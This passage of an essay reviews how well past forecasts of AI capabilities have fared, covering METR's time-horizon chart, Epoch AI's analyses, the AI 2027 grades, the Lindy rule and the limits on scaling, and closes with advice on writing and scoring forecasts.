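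METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) announced the update on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the chart's doubling time before the update at four months. It reports that exponential growth continued for some abilities on the updated chart, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

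### The S-curve dispute

In early February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the case for reading METR's chart as exponential was fragile. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had set records between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, minimising the squared error in minutes. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

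Their curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. They acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts the same for a ten-minute horizon as for a two-hour one. Squaring the errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the last few models, and over a short enough stretch almost any rising curve looks straight.

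METR had already rejected S-curves for this measure because early data can fit many different ceilings. An S-curve of the type used in the paper turns at exactly half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours. METR had published a figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December, before the paper appeared. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, came out in the same week as the paper.

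Those measurements are uncertain enough to leave some doubt, but a ceiling near four and a half hours is hard to reconcile with a model that solved most of the tasks longer than eight hours. The forecast predicted a ceiling too early, as forecasts for solar power and human lifespan did.

Ge and colleagues also modeled ability as the product of two parts, the basic model and its *reasoning*, meaning its training to work through a problem in written steps before answering. Each part follows its own S-curve. They estimated that the basic part had reached its inflection point in November 2024, after which its growth slows, and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. The combined forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 2026, then began to flatten.

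They proved a simplified version in which several S-curves of equal speed, evenly spaced in time, multiply together. Each part grows exponentially while it is far below its ceiling and stops adding to growth once it matures. If *k* parts are still improving, the total grows in proportion to e^(*kt*), so growth slows by one step whenever a part matures and ends when the last one does. Successive types of engine kept the airspeed record rising in roughly this way.

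That version predicts the fastest growth at the start, so it can't explain why growth sped up in 2024. The fitted model can, because it adds reasoning only for AI models trained to use it and treats reasoning as improving at its own rate. Its forecast of a slowdown from mid-2026 has little support so far. In November, METR used an index of benchmark scores instead of time horizons and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at roughly twice their earlier rate.

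Ge and colleagues' surviving argument is that the data alone cannot rule out a plateau and that continued exponential growth may need further advances as large as reasoning. They said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast and considered continued exponential growth plausible.

Others have found weaknesses in the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The results also depend more on statistical choices once models can solve most of the tasks (METR, 2026). One correction in 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

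METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in those figures could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The blogger could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

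### Did forecasters miss reasoning models?

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up around then, using four measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight types of curve to each measure. It then tested each curve by forecasting from a series of past dates, using only the data up to each date, and scoring the forecasts against the following six months. This penalises curves that fit past data well but predict poorly.

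Progress sped up on three of the four measures. On these, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The pace did not change on the fourth measure, WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies train their models, or because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

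The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones (reinforcement learning). Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have improved as fast. It also cannot separate the effects of reasoning from those of heavier reinforcement learning and of giving models more computing time to answer, because all three changes came within a few months. None of the eight candidate curves was an S-curve, so the test gives little evidence about whether growth will level off.

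Forecasters who simply extended the earlier line missed reasoning, the new method behind the acceleration, so their numbers were too low. This differs from a broken trend because the rate rose. Specialists knew about reasoning before it affected the trend, as they had known about the jet engine in 1937. Researchers had shown in 2022 that models did better when prompted to write out their steps, and in June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted large gains from letting models think for longer. The 2022 tournament asked for scores and dates, so its results cannot show how many participants expected the method.

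### Biological anchors

In 2020, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with biology, for example with the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up, or with all the computation performed by the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and training methods became more efficient. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

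It is too early to check the date Cotra forecast, but we can check one of the assumptions behind it. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years as methods improved. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 180. By that estimate, Cotra's assumption was too low by a factor of about 45 over five years.

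In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader suggested that a better estimate would not have helped, because social pressure would have led Cotra to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable. He noted that her later revisions moved in the same direction as general opinion. The blog's author replied that she had little freedom to choose another figure, since she had used the only existing study of such progress and had admitted rounding its figure down. Even rounding up would have given a date far too late.

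The reader answered that her 2022 revision listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none was simply an increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. So in 2020 she could have reached an earlier date in other ways. Social pressure could therefore have influenced the result, but this doesn't show that it did, and the poor data are enough to explain the largest error.

In his lifespan forecast, Kurzweil also extended a rate that was wrong from the start, but his was too high and Cotra's was too low.

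### "AI 2027" and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The average over individual predictions was 75%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the group gave more weight to the 65% figure, which averages over categories.

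| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI earning revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the group's central model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. The group also found that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had assumed, mainly because it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up that research at the starting point.

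Nine months later the group reversed its judgement about that speed-up. A METR investigation had concluded that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%.

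Many forecasters were surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The estimate of the actual speedup still rests on one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The February grades covered a range of public indicators, so the reversal on research speed does not invalidate them.

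### Forecasts that expected too much

AI has a long record of confident predictions that failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still had too few radiologists in 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020, but there were none.

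Informed optimists have also overshot on benchmarks. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but the best model then managed a little over two. The 2025 survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, gives a more balanced sample because it asked 421 people the same questions in advance. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

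| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
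| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench. Scores on SWE-bench had seemed likely to rise quickly to about 90%, where most benchmarks saturate. Early in 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the SWE-bench tests it had audited rejected correct answers, so flawed tests may explain some of the shortfall. Even people who were unusually bullish about AI underestimated its revenue by nearly half, and they expected three times as much public concern about AI as there was.

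The most serious charge that forecasts are too optimistic concerns how people use METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of the chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Converting benchmark scores to METR's scale gave a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, at a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. That was 133 times the horizon OpenAI had measured on its own researchers' tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

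The gap is large, but some of it comes from differences between the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's job. Researchers also give AI some tasks that may be impossible, which lowers its measured reliability. Anthropic's models may also be ahead of those Naam could check. His comparison works best as an argument against treating the chart as a forecast of how much real work AI can do unaided.

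### Sorting the misses

The table sorts seven of these misses by the same rules as the older ones.

| Forecast | What happened | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Low odds on the benchmark scores of 2025 | Models reached them | None: right direction, too slow |
| Olympiad gold very unlikely by 2025 | Achieved in July 2025 | None: arrived early |
| Computation needed halves every two to three years | About every eight months | None: rate measured wrongly |
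| Time horizon keeps doubling every seven months | Reasoning models sped it up | Missed novelty |
| Growth in the horizon turned in June 2025 | It continued | Premature ceiling |
| 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Broken trend |
| A million driverless taxis in 2020 | None | Unrealised invention |

The first five forecasts underestimated progress, and the last two overestimated it. Three fit no category because the forecaster named the right development but set the date too late or the level too low. An audit like Albright's would not have counted that as a miss. If Kahn and Wiener had forecast an olympiad gold for 2050, a judge in 2050 would have counted it as a success. Some of the contrast between AI forecasts and those of the 1960s therefore comes from how they are scored. AI forecasters give dates and probabilities, so people can see when they are too cautious.

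### A test from mathematics

OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians solved only one of the seven in the next 25 years. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. If all the agents worked throughout, they used roughly a hundred years of machine time.

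The superforecasters of 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 in a contest for school pupils. All the problems in that contest have known solutions, so the forecasters would hardly have expected this result fourteen months after the medal. The 2025 survey's forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but that benchmark uses questions whose answers somebody already knows. METR's scale would have been little help either. It can include a task that no person has finished only if someone estimates how long a person would need, and nobody could have estimated that reliably for Navier–Stokes. Simon and Newell predicted such an achievement in 1958, and for decades their forecast looked like a failure.

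Cotra came closest to addressing it directly in March 2026, when she suggested that most very long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size. She thought this probably would not fully work. Her tentative example of a task that can't be divided was a mathematician struggling for a year with a hard conjecture. Six months later, a large team of agents settled a famous problem of that kind in under four days.

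A dispute over credit affects how strongly the result counts against her example. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, people had already supplied the hardest idea, and the agents did the work that could be divided among them. In November, he and Alpöge released a proof of the harder version, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. They had also relied heavily on AI.

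## How should the record change forecasts of AI capabilities?

Most forecasts of AI have so far been too low, but that doesn't show that progress will continue. Chipmakers were also beating their roadmap shortly before clock speeds stalled. Anyone who forecasts AI by extending today's trends needs to estimate how likely those trends are to break and how likely the forecast is to miss an important development.

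### The Lindy rule

The Lindy rule gives a rough estimate from one number, the age of the process. If a process has lasted *T* years, the probability that it will last at least *t* more is

*P* = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, the probability is one half, so a process has an even chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted. It has a one in three chance of continuing for at least twice that long.

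Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the rule using an idea from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He assumes that a process has a constant but unknown chance *k* of ending each year, and treats every value of *k* from zero up to some maximum *K* as equally likely.

1. For a known *k*, the probability of reaching age *t* is e^(−*kt*).
2. The average of this over all values of *k* is (1 − e^(−*Kt*)) / *Kt*, which is almost exactly 1/*Kt* once *t* is large.
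3. The probability that a process of age *T* reaches age *T* + *t* is therefore 1/*K*(*T* + *t*) divided by 1/*KT*, which is *T*/(*T* + *t*).

The process doesn't have to grow sturdier with age. Its survival is evidence that *k* was small all along.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same rule by assuming that he was observing a process at a random moment in its life. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. He also applied the rule to the 44 plays running on Broadway on one day in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% range. But that range is very wide. For a play that had run six months, it extends from five more days to 19 more years.

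The rule fails when people know something about how long such processes last. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, points out that it gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. He also imagines a prisoner who knows that gas will fill the room when a 30-minute timer runs out. After 20 minutes, the rule gives the prisoner an even chance of at least 20 more, though only 10 remain.

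### Scott Alexander's two uses of the rule

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the rule to AI twice in May 2026. He first considered *scaling*, or training AI models with ever more computation. People usually date the scaling era from 2019, so it was seven years old. Under the rule, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. Alexander proposes this figure as the default for critics who predict an early plateau but can't explain what would cause it.

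He used the rule again in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which responds to people who think today's language models can never match human abilities. They often say that AI needs a new *paradigm*, a basic method on which later systems are built, and conclude that human-level AI must be far off. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Nine years later, the rule gives a chance of 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, that an equally large advance will come within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

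The two uses can be combined. Over five years, the rule gives the scaling trend a 5/12 chance of ending and gives a new paradigm a 5/14 chance of arriving. If these events are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome within five years | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7/12 × 9/14 | 37.5% |
| The trend breaks, with no new paradigm | 5/12 × 9/14 | 26.8% |
| A new paradigm arrives and the trend continues | 7/12 × 5/14 | 20.8% |
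| Both | 5/12 × 5/14 | 14.9% |

A forecast that the same methods will keep improving at the same pace for five years therefore has only slightly more than a one in three chance of being right.

A break in the trend and a new paradigm are probably not independent. Alexander argues that companies have little reason to gamble on new methods while scaling works, and that if it stopped working they would quickly try the ideas they already had. If so, breaks and new paradigms would tend to occur together. But a new method can also prevent a break, as the jet engine did for the airspeed record, and a collapse in investment could stop both scaling and the search for alternatives. Either would make the two events less likely to occur together. The rule sets the total probability of each event but not their overlap, so the chance of neither could be anywhere from 23% to 58%.

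The choice of starting date also makes a large difference. The computation used to train AI has grown fairly steadily since 2010. If scaling began then, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/18, or 11%. If the present trend began with reasoning models in 2024, the chance is 2/4, or 50%. Alexander describes the 2019 date as somewhat arbitrary.

Ord's work shows a further difficulty with the derivation above, which assumes a constant yearly risk of ending. Scaling uses more money, chips and power every year, so its risk may be rising. If the risk rises in proportion to age, the formula becomes (*T*/(*T* + *t*))², and the chance of a break within two years goes from 22% to 40%. If the risk rises exponentially, the Lindy rule no longer holds at all.

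The rule is still useful as a check on confidence. Someone who gives the trend a 2% chance of breaking within two years is claiming to know a lot about what drives it, and should be able to explain what they know.

### What could stop scaling by 2030

The most thorough public attempt to explain it is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI started from the growth in training computation and asked what else would have to grow to support it.

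| Input | Past growth | Where the trend leads by 2030 | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times a year | About 1,000 times the 2025 level | Shortage of any input below |
| Money for one large cluster of chips | 1.9 times a year | About $200 billion | Investors lose confidence |
| Training text | 2.7 times a year | Public human-written text runs out, perhaps before 2027 | Images, video and AI-generated data prove poor substitutes |
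| Stock of leading AI chips | 2.3 times a year | About 60 times the 2025 level | Factories cannot keep up |
| Power for one training run | 2.1 times a year | About 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power stations produce | Companies cannot connect enough supply |

Epoch AI concluded that none of these was clearly going to stop the trend before 2030. It considered investment the greatest uncertainty, but noted that companies had already committed to the next generation of clusters, enough to keep the trend going until about 2028. It also observed that extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well.

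The table's figures also give an estimate of when the largest runs would reach a limit. The stock of chips was growing more slowly than the computation in those runs, which Epoch AI thought possible because one run used only about 2.5% of the stock. If the computation grows 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.3-fold, that share roughly doubles each year and reaches 100% early in 2031. If the computation grows fourfold a year, the date moves to 2032, and if it grows fivefold, to 2030. Companies would run short of chips sooner because they also need them to serve customers, although they could delay the shortage by letting each run take longer.

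Construction may slow growth before then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that data centres using more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build. Meta expected to finish one such site in 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

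Epoch AI's account and the Lindy rule differ on when the trend is most likely to end. Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 12.5% chance of ending in the next year, and if it survives four years, only an 8% chance of ending in the fifth. Epoch AI's account implies a low risk while companies spend money they have already committed, and a higher one from about 2028. This is more believable because it rests on facts about chips and construction that the rule leaves out, though it includes only the limits that Epoch AI's researchers thought of.

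### A model of AI research

Epoch AI projected inputs and then read off the likely abilities. The AI Futures Project also models how better AI could speed up the research that produces it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages:

1. AI automates coding. This stage ends with an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its software engineers than do without it.
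2. AI gets better at *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until it approaches the limits of intelligence or has to wait for more computation.

The first stage extends the trend in METR's time-horizon chart and adjusts it for three possibilities. Growth in computation and staff may slow, which would bend the curve down, and AI may already be helping researchers, which would bend it up. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. The project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to produce a spread of dates.

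By August 2026 the project had become dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that uses *coding uplift*, the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives a date as follows:

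1. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings.
2. At five months each, these take about 21 months.
3. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting value, which is hard to measure. METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, but thought the true figure was higher because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029.

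The three forecasters used the same full model with different values and their own adjustments. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The forecasts also moved quickly. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 when the model came out, mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and November 2027 in August.

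METR's November report on Anthropic then surprised them all. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance. Among the simulated histories that matched the new figure, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

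This was a serious error, but the forecasters had included the right cause and underestimated its size, so they could correct the number and run the model again. Tom Davidson's older model could be corrected in the same way. It predicted human-level AI in 2040, but computation and methods improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecaster who chose a date by intuition alone can't make this kind of correction.

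### Tasks AI cannot yet do

Both methods work best on abilities that researchers can already measure. Erdil (2025), then at Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending current scores therefore underestimates AI. Scores predict progress well once a model can do a task, even badly. When models fail a task completely, there is no trend to extend, and Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from such tasks.

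His main example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what the systems of the time could do. It doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which became the main measures of AI within a decade. Like earlier technology forecasts that missed new machines, a forecast of improvements in the abilities on Ng's table could have been mostly right while covering none of these five.

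Erdil thinks economists still make this mistake. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that language models could affect by the share of those worth automating and by the likely savings. Erdil considers this reasonable for better language models, but not for AI in ten years, which will probably do things that language models could not do.

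*AI in 2030* made the same concession. It gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task that had improved little with scaling. Epoch AI thought it plausible that AI would do this before 2030, but had no trend from which to estimate a date. Within a year of the report, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem.

Erdil suggests using the human brain as a guide instead. The brain shows that some learning method can reach human ability with computation that companies already have, so only the method is missing. He assumes that the total computation needed to find it lies between what researchers have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a rough ceiling on what evolution could have used, with each tenfold step equally likely. If the total used grows 1,000-fold by 2030, researchers will cover three of the fifteen steps, which gives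 a 20% chance of success. He halves this in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10% because companies can make up for a worse method with more computation.

The 20% comes almost entirely from the untestable assumption that every step is equally likely. It is still a better estimate than zero, the probability implied by a forecast that covers only existing benchmarks.

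Some abilities may be in this position now. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reported that leading models showed no improvement over 30 attempts at a board game and stayed far below expert players. Kokotajlo thinks the two most plausible weaknesses of current methods are learning from experience and learning from little data. He thinks AI could match people at both within a few years, but says he doesn't know.

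### If AI speeds up its own research

One objection to using the historical record is that no earlier technology did the research that improved it. Aircraft did not design better aircraft, so the rate at which past trends broke may not apply to AI.

METR's report supports this objection. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for researchers. A model's ability depends on the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, and they used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that speedup, or about six- to ninefold. Cotra widens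 the range to between four and nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises her guess to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the faster researchers use up easy discoveries, the more labour they need to keep the same pace. Experiments also need chips, which AI cannot yet make faster. Phil Trammell wrote for Epoch AI in July that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results.

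The measured acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

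The objection is strong enough that a forecast for 2027 should give substantial weight to progress faster than the past trend. It is a weaker reason to ignore the record. Kurzweil also forecast acceleration, from a starting rate that nobody had measured. AI forecasters are in a better position because of the measurement at Anthropic, but a feedback loop still needs chips, power and useful ideas, and any of them can run short.

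### If spending cannot keep growing

An objection from the opposite direction is that the size of the economy limits how long AI spending and revenue can keep growing at their recent rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year, and its spending has been growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion, and a fourth to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. The AI Futures Project calculated in 2025 that leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion, close to the whole world's annual output, around the end of 2031.

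Those growth rates will certainly fall, probably before 2030, but AI can keep improving after they do. Epoch AI projects that the cost of the largest cluster will grow by a factor of only 1.9 a year, so growth in Anthropic's spending could slow a lot without falling below that pace. Much of that spending pays for running models for customers, and better methods can replace some of the missing computation.

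The objection matters more for the 2030s. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on a discussion forum, predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. At that rate, repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If reasoning training also fails to produce new general abilities, and AI hasn't reached some crucial threshold by then, the next large advance could take decades. A single growth rate from 2026 to 2040 is therefore hard to defend, even for someone who expects rapid progress until 2029.

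### If the 1960s are a poor guide

Audits of 1960s forecasts are limited evidence about AI forecasts. Kahn and Wiener listed inventions up to 33 years ahead, most without supporting measurements. AI forecasters usually look one to five years ahead, have many measurements and give probabilities. The 45% hit rate of one list and the RAND panels' 18% are therefore poor estimates of the chance that an AI forecast is right.

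For forecasting AI, the mistakes in past forecasts are more useful than the percentages that came true. Kahn and Wiener covered medicine and cryptography poorly, and even after decades of progress, the 2016 picture of AI left out programming and mathematics. Farmer and Lafond's tests on 53 technologies are a closer comparison for AI forecasts than futurism is, and they show how quickly errors grow with the length of a forecast, even when it extends a well-measured trend.

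The semiconductor roadmap is an even closer parallel to AI, because chip engineers had good data, short product cycles and plenty of money, as AI companies do now. Yet they left heat out of their clock-speed forecasts for years after they knew about the problem. This suggests that AI forecasters should look for limits they already know about but have left out of their calculations.

### Writing and scoring a forecast

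Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 expects AI to keep improving at its recent pace through 2031. The record supports four practices that would make this forecast more reliable and easier to correct.

The forecaster should first name the inputs that the trend depends on and state how fast each has to grow. For AI these include computation, money, chips, power, training data and the work of human and AI researchers. If AI progress then slows while every input grows as expected, the error lies in the assumed relationship between inputs and capabilities.

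The forecaster also needs to estimate, at least roughly, the date by which growth in each input must slow. On the figures above, a single training run would need every leading AI chip by about 2031, and Anthropic's spending would reach an impossible level by about 2030. Given these dates, the forecaster would assign a high probability to continued rapid growth until about 2028 and a lower one after that. They might also name the sign of trouble to expect first, such as delays in building data centres.

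The next step is to reserve some probability for developments that are not on the list. The Lindy rule's 36% chance of a new paradigm within five years is a reasonable starting point, which the forecaster can adjust for facts about the field. For example, Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers will bring the next paradigm sooner than the rule suggests.

This allowance should widen the forecast in both directions. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. A similar adjustment had worked well for him with an earlier model, but the next big surprise was in the direction of faster progress. An unlisted development can stop a trend or speed it up, and reasoning, the best-documented one in AI so far, sped it up.

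At the end of 2031, somebody should check how many of the forecast's predictions came true and how many of the ten most important AI developments since 2026 it had listed. The forecaster should set the rules for choosing those ten now. One forecast can't show whether 36% was the right probability to reserve for a major unlisted development. If forecasters reserved 36% for each of twenty technologies and that figure was right, such a development should turn up in about seven of them.
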